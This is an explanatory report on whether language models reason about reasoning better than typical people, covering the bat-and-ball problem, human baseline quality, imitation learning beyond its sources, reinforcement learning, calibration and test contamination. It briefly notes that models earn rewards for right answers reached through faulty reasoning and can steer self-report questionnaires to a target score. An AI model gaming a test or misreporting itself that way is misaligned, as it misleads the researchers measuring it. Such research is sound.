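# Can language models trained on human text reason about reasoning better than the average person?

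## What counts as reasoning about reasoning, and who the average person is

Reasoning about reasoning is thinking about thinking, whether one's own or someone else's. A student who works out a sum is reasoning about numbers. When she rereads her working and doubts a line, she is reasoning about her own reasoning. A teacher who guesses which mistake the class will make is reasoning about other people's reasoning. Psychologists have studied these abilities in people since the 1970s. In the past few years, researchers have given similar tests to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn by predicting human writing. The models beat typical people on some tests and do worse on others. On quite a few, whether models or people do better depends on what the test measured and which people took it.

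### Two levels of thinking

Object-level reasoning is reasoning about a problem, while meta-level reasoning is reasoning about a piece of reasoning, one's own or someone else's. Psychology took this vocabulary from logic. In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) borrowed it from the mathematician David Hilbert ("metamathematics") and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap ("metalanguage"). They wanted to explain a narrower subject, metacognition, which is the monitoring and regulating of one's own thinking. The developmental psychologist John Flavell had helped make metacognition a field of study in the 1970s.

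In Nelson and Narens's account, the meta-level contains a working model of the object-level, and information flows between the two. Monitoring is the upward flow, which informs the meta-level about the state of the object-level, as when a reader notices that they don't really know something. Control is the downward flow, which starts, continues or stops an activity, as when the reader then decides to read the page again. Nelson and Narens compared monitoring and control to listening and speaking on a telephone. Speaking gives the speaker no new information, so control needs monitoring to guide it. Monitoring is possible without control, though, and their example is a time traveller who can watch history but not change it. A language model could also monitor without control if it accurately estimated its own uncertainty but didn't change what it did in response.

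People are not especially good at any of this. Nelson and Narens describe an experiment in which college students were told to study each item for as long as they needed to be sure of getting everything right on a later recall test. They recalled 49%. The students could study each item only once, and people do learn things thoroughly in ordinary life, so the figure doesn't show how much people deceive themselves in general. But a model clearly doesn't need perfect self-knowledge to meet the human standard.

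Nelson and Narens also sensibly treated what people say about their own minds as behaviour to explain, much as an optician studies a telescope for its distortions instead of trusting the view through it. When a model puts 90% on an answer, that number is likewise an output to explain, and it means something only once someone has compared it with the model's record of right and wrong answers.

Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Metacognition in LLMs* and found that "metacognition" has no settled meaning when applied to language models. Many papers use the word for any procedure in which a model reviews and revises its output. Others use it for the ability to evaluate one's competence from internal representations, or for the assessment of whether the model knows something. One definition requires a model to maintain its performance by changing strategy when the task changes,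 with observable signs that it did so. A model could easily meet the loosest definition and fail the strictest, so nobody can check the claim that language models have metacognition until the claim specifies which definition it uses.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) set out Google DeepMind's proposed taxonomy of mental abilities. They define metacognition much as psychologists do, as a system's knowledge of its own cognitive processes and its ability to monitor and control them. They classify reasoning about other people's thoughts separately, as social cognition. In *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, Steyvers and Peters (2025) distinguish metacognition from theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend) by privileged access, meaning that people can access their own thoughts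 in a way they cannot access anyone else's. It is much less clear whether a language model has such access to its own processes.

This report distinguishes declarative knowledge of a skill, which is being able to state what the skill is and how it is done, from procedural skill, which is being able to do it in new cases. Many people can recite the advice to check an answer against every condition in the question and still hand in an answer that breaks one. (Psychologists often divide this slightly differently. In Liu and colleagues' scheme, declarative knowledge is what people know about themselves as learners, procedural knowledge is how they apply strategies, and conditional knowledge covers when and why a strategy fits.) Advice about checking one's work is common in the text that models learn from, so a model's fluent account of how to check is weak evidence that it checks.

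### One sum, four tasks

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. What does the ball cost? The number that comes to mind is 10 cents, and it is wrong: the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs *b* dollars, then *b* + (*b* + 1.00) = 1.10, which makes *b* five cents. The problem comes from Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, and 10 cents is its lure, the wrong answer that a trick question is built to suggest. The same sum yields four different tasks:

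- Solving: what does the ball cost?
- Error-finding: someone writes "the total is $1.10 and the bat is $1.00, so the ball is 10 cents". Where does this go wrong? (The writer has taken "$1.00 more than the ball" to mean "$1.00".)
- Prediction: what will most people answer?
- Self-rating: how likely is it that your own answer is right?

Solving is an object-level task, although escaping the lure usually takes a moment of monitoring. Frederick found 10 cents crossed out next to 5 cents on people's answer sheets, and never the reverse. He also observed that nearly everyone who avoids the lure gets the right answer, so catching the mistake amounts to solving the problem. Error-finding is still a different ability, because people given that task are told the hard part, that there is an error. Someone who would have written 10 cents may spot the slip once told to look for one, while someone who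 does the algebra without hesitating may have no idea how another person got to 10.

A small change in the wording of a prediction task can reverse whether people who solve a problem look better at predicting others' answers than people who get it wrong. Frederick asked people what share of others would solve the bat-and-ball problem. Those who had solved it said 62%, and those who had answered 10 cents said 92%. Both figures were far too high. *Cognitive Reflection Test* (Brañas-Garza, Kujal and Lenkei, 2015) pooled results from 118 studies and found that only 32% of people had solved it, so the solvers' estimate was closer. If Frederick had asked for the most common answer instead, people who fall for the lure and assume that everyone thinks as they do would say 10 cents and be right, though for a bad reason. Solvers who expect 62% of people to succeed would say 5 cents and be wrong.

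Self-rating is different again, because a good score depends on how closely confidence matches accuracy, even when accuracy is low. A person who answers 10 cents but gives that answer only a 30% chance of being right has judged their own reasoning fairly well despite getting the sum wrong, while someone who answers 5 cents and gives it a 50% chance has solved the problem but judged their reasoning poorly. The 92% estimate suggests that most people who answer 10 cents have no such doubt. Frederick inferred that they thought the problem was too easy to get wrong.

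Language models are harder to test because this problem, its solution and the statistics on how people fail it are widely available online. A model could therefore answer the first three tasks well from memory. Changing the numbers helps only if the new version still has a tempting wrong answer. In Frederick's own variant, a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together, and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. People do much better on this version because no wrong answer comes to mind and they have to calculate.

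### How training bears on the question

Language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining. The model receives a stretch of text, assigns probabilities to what comes next, and adjusts its internal numbers to make the actual continuation more probable. The training text is vast and includes textbooks on logic, worked solutions, bad arguments, and people correcting each other. Pretraining rewards the likely continuation, which is often but not always correct.

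Post-training comes afterwards and shapes how the model answers and solves problems. Developers reward answers that human raters prefer and solutions that a program can check. Liu and colleagues note that training on human preferences can systematically alter a model's internal uncertainty. Steyvers and Peters suggest that models seldom express uncertainty partly because raters tend to dislike answers that contain it. A test of a chatbot's confidence therefore measures the model after post-training, including how it has learned to express doubt.

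A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The nearest human equivalent is a person with scrap paper and no time limit. This usually improves the model's accuracy, but not necessarily its self-knowledge. Liu and colleagues cite work in which long chains raised accuracy but made the model worse at judging its own answers.

### Who took the test

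In these studies, "the average person" means whoever the researchers recruited. Frederick gave 3,428 people, most of them students, a three-question test made up of the bat-and-ball problem and two others with similarly tempting wrong answers. The medians below come from the score distributions he published for each location.

| Group | People | Mean score (of 3) | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | 61 | 2.18 | 2 |
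| Princeton University | 121 | 1.63 | 2 |
| Picnickers at a Boston fireworks display | 195 | 1.53 | 2 |
| University of Michigan, Ann Arbor | 1,267 | 1.18 | 1 |
| Online volunteers | 525 | 1.10 | 1 |
| University of Toledo | 138 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Everyone, other sites included | 3,428 | 1.24 | 1 |

A model that averages 1.2 over many runs would score higher than the students at Toledo and Ann Arbor but lower than the picnickers, who were rewarded with an ice cream bar and some of whom may have conferred. It would score below the mean of the whole sample but above the median. Whether the same model beats the average person therefore depends on who is in the comparison group and which average is used. Frederick made the same point about disagreements between psychology experiments in an interview for *Would you take the bird in the hand*, suggesting that one team might have tested at Toledo and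 the other at Princeton.

Brañas-Garza and colleagues pooled many studies with a total of 44,558 participants and found that 38% got none of the three questions right and 18% got all of them. Students did better than non-students, so a comparison with undergraduates sets a higher bar than one with the public, at least on this kind of problem. Burnell and colleagues propose testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education under the same conditions as the AI. They would report the percentage of people the system outperforms rather than use one number to represent everyone. This is a good proposal, though the education requirement would make the sample more schooled than the adult population as a whole.

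Many studies recruit crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay through sites such as Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Any earlier exposure to the famous puzzles seems mostly not to help them. Meyer, Zhou and Frederick (2023), in *The non-effects of repeated exposure to the Cognitive Reflection Test*, followed 14,053 Mechanical Turk workers who took the test up to 25 times, and each exposure added an average of 0.024 correct answers.

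Paying people for correct answers matters a little. Brañas-Garza and colleagues found no effect, but the studies they compared differed in many other ways. Yechiam and Zeif, in *Revisiting the effect of incentivization on cognitive reflection*, used a better design, including only studies that tested paid and unpaid conditions side by side. They found a small benefit of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Given the spread of scores in Frederick's sample, that is roughly 0.2 of a question, or a seventh of the gap between Toledo and MIT. It would raise a mean of 1.24 to about 1.47, so a model scoring 1.4 would score above the unpaid group but below the paid one.

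Time can matter much more, though the clearest evidence comes from questions about pictures, not tests of metacognition. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested people on the same 960 questions under several viewing conditions, and also tested 20 models on them. People who saw each image for 80 milliseconds and read the question only afterwards got 66.9% right. People who read the question first and could look for as long as they liked got 81.0%. Thirteen of the 20 models scored higher than the first group, but only six scored higher than the second. The answer format also mattered. On a subset of the questions, people's accuracy fell by 16 to 21 percentage points when they chose from the original list of options instead of between two.

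Few published baselines give enough detail to judge such things. Kang and colleagues audited 101 reports that introduced benchmarks of this kind and found that 52 had no human score and only one stated a time limit for its human participants. Brañas-Garza and colleagues had no record of whether people who took the reflection test on a computer could also work on paper, which matters when comparing them with a reasoning model that writes pages of working. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, requires developers to state how many people took part, how they recruited them, under what conditions they tested them, and how the human test differed from the model's. The same requirements would suit tests of reasoning.

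The newest problem is that online participants may be consulting a language model. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, recorded keystrokes and pasting during a privacy survey in mid-2025. They suspected AI help in under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. Each group had only about 50 people, the researchers could not confirm their suspicions, and they counted anyone with even one AI-assisted written answer, including those where the AI had only corrected the grammar. Simply asking participants not to use AI reduced suspected use on Prolific to zero.

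Other figures differ because they count different things. The Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a survey of about 800 Prolific users in which nearly a third admitted using language models in some of their survey work. That question covered their whole history on the site. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a study that looked for text no human had written. It flagged fewer than 1% of around 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Prolific paid for the study and has not let outside researchers examine the detector, as one critic pointed out. Mechanical Turk did worst in both studies that compared platforms, so a baseline collected there since chatbots became common is suspect.

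Researchers often rely on participants to report using such aids. PsyPost's *Early AI models exhibit human-like errors but ChatGPT-4 outperforms humans* describes a comparison of people with ChatGPT. The team recruited 500 people on Prolific and excluded those who admitted to using such aids, but anyone who used them without saying so was still counted in the human average.

Undetected AI use by many people in a human baseline would distort the two main kinds of comparison. It would make models look worse at reasoning than they are relative to unaided people, and better at knowing when they are wrong. HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes an experiment in which some 500 people worked on reasoning problems from the American law school admission test, half of them with AI. Everyone could earn extra by judging their own performance accurately. *Users of generative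 AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the AI users scored higher than those who worked alone and overestimated their results by a wide margin.

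## Can a model trained to predict human text do better than the people who wrote it?

One argument would settle these comparisons before anyone runs them. It goes like this:

1. A language model learns to imitate its training text.
2. People wrote that text.
3. An imitator can at best match whoever it imitates.
4. So a language model can at best match people.

Even if a model could not do better than the people who wrote its training text, it could still beat the average person. Those writers include logicians and judges, and a model that matched them would be much better than most people at reasoning about reasoning. The argument that a model cannot surpass the people it learned from fails for some reflective skills and partly holds for another, judging one's own answers.

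Language models are trained to imitate human text, but they can do so by methods that none of the writers used. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares this with evolution, which shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, although someone doing a sum is thinking about neither. The essay also cites researchers at Anthropic, who found that Claude predicts where a line will end by tracking its position along a helix in a six-dimensional space and rotating the helix to make comparisons. Presumably no human writer has broken lines that way. The example shows that a model's method needn't be human, but not that it is better than ours, since people also handle line breaks well.

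People wrote most pretraining text, but they didn't decide everything they wrote down. The results section of a scientific paper records what happened in a laboratory, so a model that predicts it well has learned something about the laboratory as well as about scientists. In post-training, the model often writes much of the text itself.

### Predicting a text and writing it

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky disputes the third step, that an imitator can't surpass whoever it imitates. Suppose a web page lists numbers followed by their prime factors, such as 8,633 followed by 89 and 97. The person who wrote it could have picked two primes and multiplied them. A model that predicts text from left to right is given 8,633 first and has to factor it, which becomes much harder than multiplying as the primes grow. Writers also spend hours on paragraphs that a model has to predict word by word,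 with a fixed amount of computation for each word. The model has to predict people's mistakes too, and someone who could predict exactly which mistakes you'll make would understand your reasoning better than you do.

Critics accepted that the prediction task doesn't limit a model to human ability, but replied that this doesn't show how capable any trained model becomes, because training stops far short of perfect prediction. One critic gave the example of a rock paper scissors game in which you see your opponent's next move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play is very hard because it requires breaking the encryption. But a player who ignores the message and moves at random still wins a third of the time, and training might never produce a better player.

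The critics are right that Yudkowsky's argument removes a supposed barrier without showing that any model has got past it. They also point out that the easiest way to predict a person's systematic errors is often to copy the process that causes them. This matters for reflective skills because a model might then acquire a human bias, when we'd want it to know about the bias and avoid it. We need experiments to find out which happens.

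### A chess model that outplayed its sources

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, ran such an experiment with chess, where ratings measure skill fairly precisely. They use "transcendence" to mean that a model outperforms the best of the experts who produced its data. They trained small networks only to predict the next character in game records from the public chess site Lichess. The training text contained moves and results, but not the board, the rules or the players' ratings. The researchers capped the ratings of the players in the data at 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500, and then had each network play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

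The networks trained on games by players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at a rating of roughly 1,500. The network trained on games by players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass those players.

The chess networks beat the players they learned from only at low temperatures. Temperature is a setting that controls how a model chooses among its own predictions. At temperature 1, the model plays each move with the probability it predicted. Lower temperatures make it play the most probable move more often. If it gives two candidate moves probabilities of 60% and 40%, then under the usual formula it plays the first one 69% of the time at temperature 0.5 and 98% of the time at 0.1. Near zero, it always plays its top choice.

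Zhang and colleagues proved why, for an idealised case. Suppose *k* experts contribute equally and all face the same positions, and the model has unlimited data and can fit any pattern. Its predictions then equal the average of the experts' choices, so playing at temperature 1 amounts to picking an expert at random for every move. If the experts' average scores are *R*₁ to *R*ₖ, the model's score is

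(*R*₁ + … + *R*ₖ) / *k*,

which can't exceed the largest of them. So in this setting the ceiling argument is a theorem about faithful imitators. At a low temperature the model stops being faithful. It plays whatever move the experts collectively favour, and it surpasses them all exactly when that favourite is better, on average, than the best expert's play. The proof covers two cases in which this happens: a single expert who plays well but sometimes moves at random, and several experts who are each right in their own area and random elsewhere. In both, the errors are scattered.

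The chess results mostly fit this account. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, with much larger gains in a few positions, as one would expect if the main benefit is fewer blunders. To explain the failure at 1,500, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1,000 resembles a 1,500 player who makes random slips, while a 1,500 player doesn't resemble a 2,000 player in the same way. They found less variety in the stronger players' moves but could measure it only in common positions, so the explanation is only plausible. They also caution that removing errors is not evidence of new abstract reasoning. Even so, making fewer slips might be enough to beat the average person.

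### When voting helps and when it hurts

Suppose three judges each decide whether an argument is sound. Each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. So the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 101 such judges, it is right about 98% of the time.

Now suppose the argument is flawed but appealing, so that each judge is right only 40% of the time. A majority of three is then right with probability 0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.352, which is worse than a single judge. With 101 judges the figure falls to about 2%. Voting amplifies the judges' lean, whether it is toward the right answer or the wrong one. It doesn't help when the judges all make the same mistakes, because the majority is then right only as often as a single judge.

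So lowering the temperature should reduce a model's careless errors but increase its popular ones, such as answering 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem. However, a language model averages over passages of text rather than people, so what it learns depends on who writes about a topic. Most people may fall for a puzzle even though most pages that discuss it explain the trick.

### Which reflective skills could a model pick up this way?

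In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways a model can surpass its sources: denoising, selection and generalisation. To test these, they invented a network of facts about fictional people and places, created simulated experts who each knew part of it, and trained models on paragraphs that the experts "wrote".

Denoising is the voting effect. When each of 100 experts had only 20% of the facts right, the model still got over 80% right. The sums above don't rule this out, because they assume judges with only two options. Here each expert made different mistakes, so the truth could be the most common answer without being the majority answer.

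Selection requires experts to write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 20% of the time in the other's. On an even mix of questions, each scores 55%. If each writes 80% of the text in their own field, a model that imitates the text exactly scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76%, so it beats both even at temperature 1. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that all experts contribute equally on every question. In the experiment, models got nearly everything right even when each expert knew just 1% of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they mostly kept to their subjects. Selection can also work when most people make the same error, whereas denoising can't.

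Generalisation, which means combining what different experts know to answer a question that none of them could, was much harder. Models answered 34% of such questions correctly, against 20% for a simple shortcut based on which names and relations often occur together. Letting the model write out the intermediate step raised the figure to over 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that writing out the step turns the task back into selection, since some expert knows each step. Their scheme leaves out what they call skill discovery.

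These experiments tested recall of invented facts, so applying them to judgement requires some extrapolation. Selection seems the best fit for judging arguments, because referees, editors and teachers of logic write far more criticism of arguments than other people do, and presumably better criticism. Denoising should also help where readers miss different flaws, but not where nearly everyone finds the same bad argument convincing. Selection has an unusual advantage in working out what others think, because people write a great deal about their own beliefs and motives and are often the best available source on them. A model would need generalisation to apply a statistician's habits of checking in a field where few statisticians write, and the evidence that it can is thinner.

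### Learning from checked answers

So far, we have discussed learning from text that people wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model instead tries things, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that imitation alone is unlikely to make models better than people in many important areas. They argue that rewards based on human ratings also limit models, because raters can't reward a strategy if they don't see its merit. They want rewards that come from the world, such as exam results or measurements. Their example is AlphaProof, a mathematics system that started with about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

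Rewards for answers that a program can check have become central to reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an unusually pure case, a model called R1-Zero. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts, and a program scored each one for a correct final answer and for following the required format. The training then compared each attempt with its group:

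advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and we ignore the format score, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so the model becomes more likely to write attempts like the correct ones. The formula doesn't depend on whether a person would have written them. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Voting, which takes the most common of several answers, raised it to 86.7%, well above the average human competitor, who is already much better at mathematics than the average person.

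R1-Zero also began to write longer solutions, in which it reconsidered steps and tried alternatives. The reinforcement learning included no worked examples of this. But its base model had been trained on a great deal of human text, including text in which people change their minds, so it didn't have to learn to check its work from scratch.

Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning adds. The usual test, explained in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) notes that studies commonly find the trained model wins on single attempts but has no lead when both models get very many. Such a model has only become more reliable at what the original could already do. But *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training on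 simple steps can make long chains of them possible. This is plausible because a model that gets each of ten steps right 70% of the time completes the chain 3% of the time, while at 95% per step it completes it 60% of the time. A review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), concludes that the answer depends on how close the original model already is to succeeding. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, every advantage is zero and the model gets no signal about what would have worked.

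The outcome of this dispute matters little to whether models can do better than people. A model that makes a thousand attempts at a problem is not limited to what people have produced. If one attempt contains a new idea, and a program can check that it works, training can make such successes routine.

In a result from May 2026, a model went beyond what any person had written. The mathematician Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI (2026) reports that mathematicians had long believed arrangements based on a square grid to be essentially the best possible. An OpenAI model proved them wrong by constructing arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) such pairs for some fixed δ above zero and infinitely many values of *n*. Outside mathematicians checked the proof, and one of them showed that δ can be 0.014. A vote among experts would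 have given the wrong answer, so averaging their opinions can't explain the result. The proof uses known tools from algebraic number theory, which experts in that field hadn't expected to matter for this problem, and that looks a lot like generalisation. OpenAI describes the system as a general-purpose reasoning model and doesn't credit any one stage of its training. The result therefore refutes the claim that a model can't do better than the people who wrote its training text, but doesn't show that reinforcement learning made this possible. Bigger results have followed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that a mathematician found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude.

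### Why self-monitoring is different

None of this makes a model good at knowing when it is wrong. The standard reward for a correct answer is the same whether the model was 10% or 99% confident in it. A correct answer can also earn the reward when it rests on faulty reasoning, a risk that *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) points out. A model could become superhuman at mathematics this way while learning very little about its own error rate.

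Human text doesn't show a model how likely its own answers are to be wrong, because it records people's mistakes and not the model's. When someone writes "I'm fairly sure the treaty was signed in 1848", the doubt reflects that person's memory. A model should be more confident than the writer if it has read the date a thousand times, and less confident if it has never come across it. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) adds that a model learns from text what confident people sound like, but not how often their confidence is justified. Denoising the doubts of a million writers gives a decent estimate of how hard a question is for people, but not for the model. Selection needs a source who knows the subject, and nobody can have written about a model's particular errors before the model exists. Generalisation has little to combine for the same reason.

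The examples used in post-training can make matters worse, since they tend to show finished answers. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted identical errors either in a user's message or in the model's own reply and tested 14 open models without reasoning training. He defined the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message).

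The blind spot averaged 64.5%, so a model that recovered from 80% of the user's errors would recover from only about 28% of the same errors in its own reply. In several common training sets without reasoning traces, the typical example contained no words of self-correction such as "wait". Adding "Wait" after the error shrank the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could often spot the mistakes but didn't check for them unprompted. However, these errors were planted, which makes the models look better than they are. When Tsui showed models mistakes that they had really made and left uncorrected, as if someone else had made them, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. The models may have been unable to recognise the rest.

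Developers can reward self-monitoring directly, because a program can check confidence against correctness. One such reward is *z* − (*c* − *z*)², where *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the stated confidence. A model that is right 60% of the time gets a higher average reward for reporting 60% confidence than for reporting 95%, because the squared term subtracts an average of 0.24 in the first case and 0.36 in the second. The formula doesn't depend on how well people monitor themselves, so it doesn't limit the model to a human level.

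In practice, a model's initial tendency to express high confidence limits how much this training helps. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three open models gave confidence below 50% on fewer than 5% of their answers. Because a model rarely gives low confidence, it is rarely rewarded for doing so. When the researchers trained one of these models with the reward above, its confidence moved closer to its accuracy on average but became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Both measures improved when they first had the model answer each training question 50 times and taught it confidence levels based on how often it had succeeded. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) likewise reports that training a model on its own right and wrong answers turned many confident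 errors into uncertain ones.

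## Knowing the description of a skill and having the skill

Training can give a model abilities that the writers of its training text lacked, but a high test score may not show that it has. The same text contains many of the tests and a great deal of writing about how to pass them. The sceptical argument goes like this:

1. The text that models learn from contains the tests, and descriptions of the skills that the tests measure.
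2. Knowing that text can be enough for a high score.
3. A high score is good evidence of skill in people only because people who lack the skill go wrong in a few predictable ways, which the test catches.
4. Models that lack the skill may go wrong in other ways, which the test misses.
5. So a high score is not good evidence that a model has the skill.

The bat-and-ball problem shows why the third premise is plausible. Nearly everyone who gets it wrong says 10 cents, so this one question identifies almost everyone who doesn't stop to check. A model that had memorised the answer would answer correctly without checking anything.

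Even if the argument is sound, a model's exam score still predicts its scores on similar questions. As Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues point out in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a model that gets 95% of a random sample of exam questions right should get about 95% of the others right too. The argument gives us reason to doubt the other conclusions we would draw if a person got the same score, but it doesn't show that models lack the skill.

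### How close the training text comes to the test

A model can have met a test more or less directly. In the case of the bat-and-ball problem, it may have read:

- The exact item with its answer, in which case it only has to remember.
- A paraphrase, such as a racket and a shuttlecock that cost $2.20 together, with the racket costing $2.00 more. It then has to match the pattern and change the numbers.
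- An explanation of why people fall for the trap. It then has to recognise the trap elsewhere, for example in a school with 110 pupils and 100 more girls than boys. (There are 5 boys, though 10 comes to mind.)
- General advice to check a first answer against every condition in the question. It then has to do all the checking itself.

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. Someone who reads about the bat-and-ball problem and then spots the trap in the school problem has learned something, and it would be odd not to say the same of a model. The second premise is therefore strong when the model has seen the exact item, but weak when it has seen only general advice.

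Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, looked for contamination in MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions. They searched the web for 513 of the questions, nine from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They counted a question as contaminated if the top five results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. By this measure, 13.8% of the questions were contaminated.

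GPT-4o then reworded 100 other questions, once as a paraphrase and once in an indirect form that describes things instead of naming them. Six models averaged 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions. Familiar wording probably helped. Despite the paper's title, no people took the test, so the reworded questions may simply have been harder. GPT-4o, which wrote them, was the only model that didn't lose points on the indirect versions. The paper's tables are also inconsistent. Averaged by subject, accuracy on the originals was 66.0%, which would make the drop 11.5 points instead of 7. The largest drops, of 19.8 points, were in law and ethics, but each subject had only about 17 questions, so a drop that size is three or four questions per model.

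In a third experiment, the researchers hid part of each question and asked the models to restore it. This test classed 72.5% of the questions as memorised, which is surely too high. When the hidden part was a long word in the question, the models restored it exactly 47.4% of the time. Reddy M and Karmakar compare this with picking a word at random from the whole vocabulary, but someone who had never seen the question could often guess the word from its context. Guessing is a harder way to explain how the models restored a hidden wrong answer word for word, which they did 14.2% of the time. The results for DeepSeek-R1 look like a fault in the test, because the model scored 29.2% on the original questions, barely better than guessing among four options, and never restored a word exactly.

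The models' training data included some of these questions, which seems to have raised their scores by several points. Even on the indirect versions, they scored more than twice what would be expected from guessing.

Questionnaires that ask models about themselves are in a worse position. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four questionnaires about personality, values, moral views and "dark" traits. They first gave each model only a questionnaire's name and an item number, and asked for the item. The models' versions averaged 0.31 for similarity to the real items, where 1 means identical in meaning. A plain definition of the trait scored 0.32, so the typical model showed no sign of remembering the wording. GPT-5 did, scoring 0.56. When a key word in an item was hidden, GPT-5 supplied it 79% of the time,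 compared with an average of 39%.

The models did much better on scoring. They matched items to the traits those items measure with an average score of 0.94 out of 1, where guessing among five traits would give 0.2. This is weak evidence of contamination, because anyone who knows what extraversion is can tell which trait "talkative" belongs to. But when the researchers told GPT-5 to aim for a particular score, its answers missed by an average of 0.10 points, compared with 1.73 for random answers on a five-point scale. A questionnaire about how carefully a model thinks is therefore nearly worthless as a measure of that, whether or not the questionnaire was in the model's training data. People can fake such answers too, but researchers have decades of data on how people's answers relate to what they do.

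### Why a few questions are enough for people

Mancoridis and colleagues put the third and fourth premises in mathematical form. Let *X* be all the strings of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function

*f*: *X* → {0, 1},

which labels each string as a valid use of the concept (1) or not (0). Exactly one interpretation, *f*\*, is correct. *F*ₕ is the set of interpretations that people might hold, and *F*ₗ is the set that language models might hold. A keystone is a smallest possible set of strings *S* such that

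if *f* is in *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*.

In other words, a person who gets the keystone questions right must have understood the concept.

A haiku in English has three lines of five, seven and five syllables. Suppose people only ever hold one of three interpretations: the correct one, a version with five, eight and five syllables, or the idea that any three-line poem is a haiku. Asking whether a particular poem of five, eight and five syllables is a haiku is then a keystone, because only people with the correct interpretation answer no. A model that rejected only poems with an eight-syllable line would also reject this one, but it would accept a sonnet as a haiku. This is potemkin understanding, named after the fake villages of legend, in which the model's interpretation, *f*, agrees with the correct one, *f*\*, on the whole keystone but differs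 from it elsewhere.

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that keystones are valid tests for models if *F*ₗ = *F*ₕ, meaning that models misunderstand concepts in exactly the ways people do. This condition is stronger than necessary. Models could have any number of strange misunderstandings and the test would still be valid, provided that none of those misunderstandings let a model pass it. So a sceptic can't just point out that models are unlike us, but has to show for each test that a model could pass it without the skill.

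Psychologists have a related requirement called measurement invariance. Before they compare two groups' average scores, they check that people with the same level of a trait answer the items in the same way in both groups. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) would require this check before any direct comparison of human and model scores. This standard is demanding because trivial changes can alter a model's answers. The review *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) describes moral judgments that reversed when researchers relabelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". It also sets out a causal theory of validity, under which a test measures an attribute only if the test-taker has it and changes in it cause changes in the score.

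### Defining a concept and using it

To look for potemkin understanding, Mancoridis and colleagues first asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025 to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. The researchers then tested whether each model could use the concepts it had correctly defined.

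| Task | What the model had to do | Labels collected | Published failure rate | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying | Decide whether an example is an instance of the concept | 2,030 | 0.55 | about 27% |
| Generating | Write an example that meets set conditions | 224 | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | Change an example so that it does or doesn't fit the concept | 791 | 0.40 | 40% |

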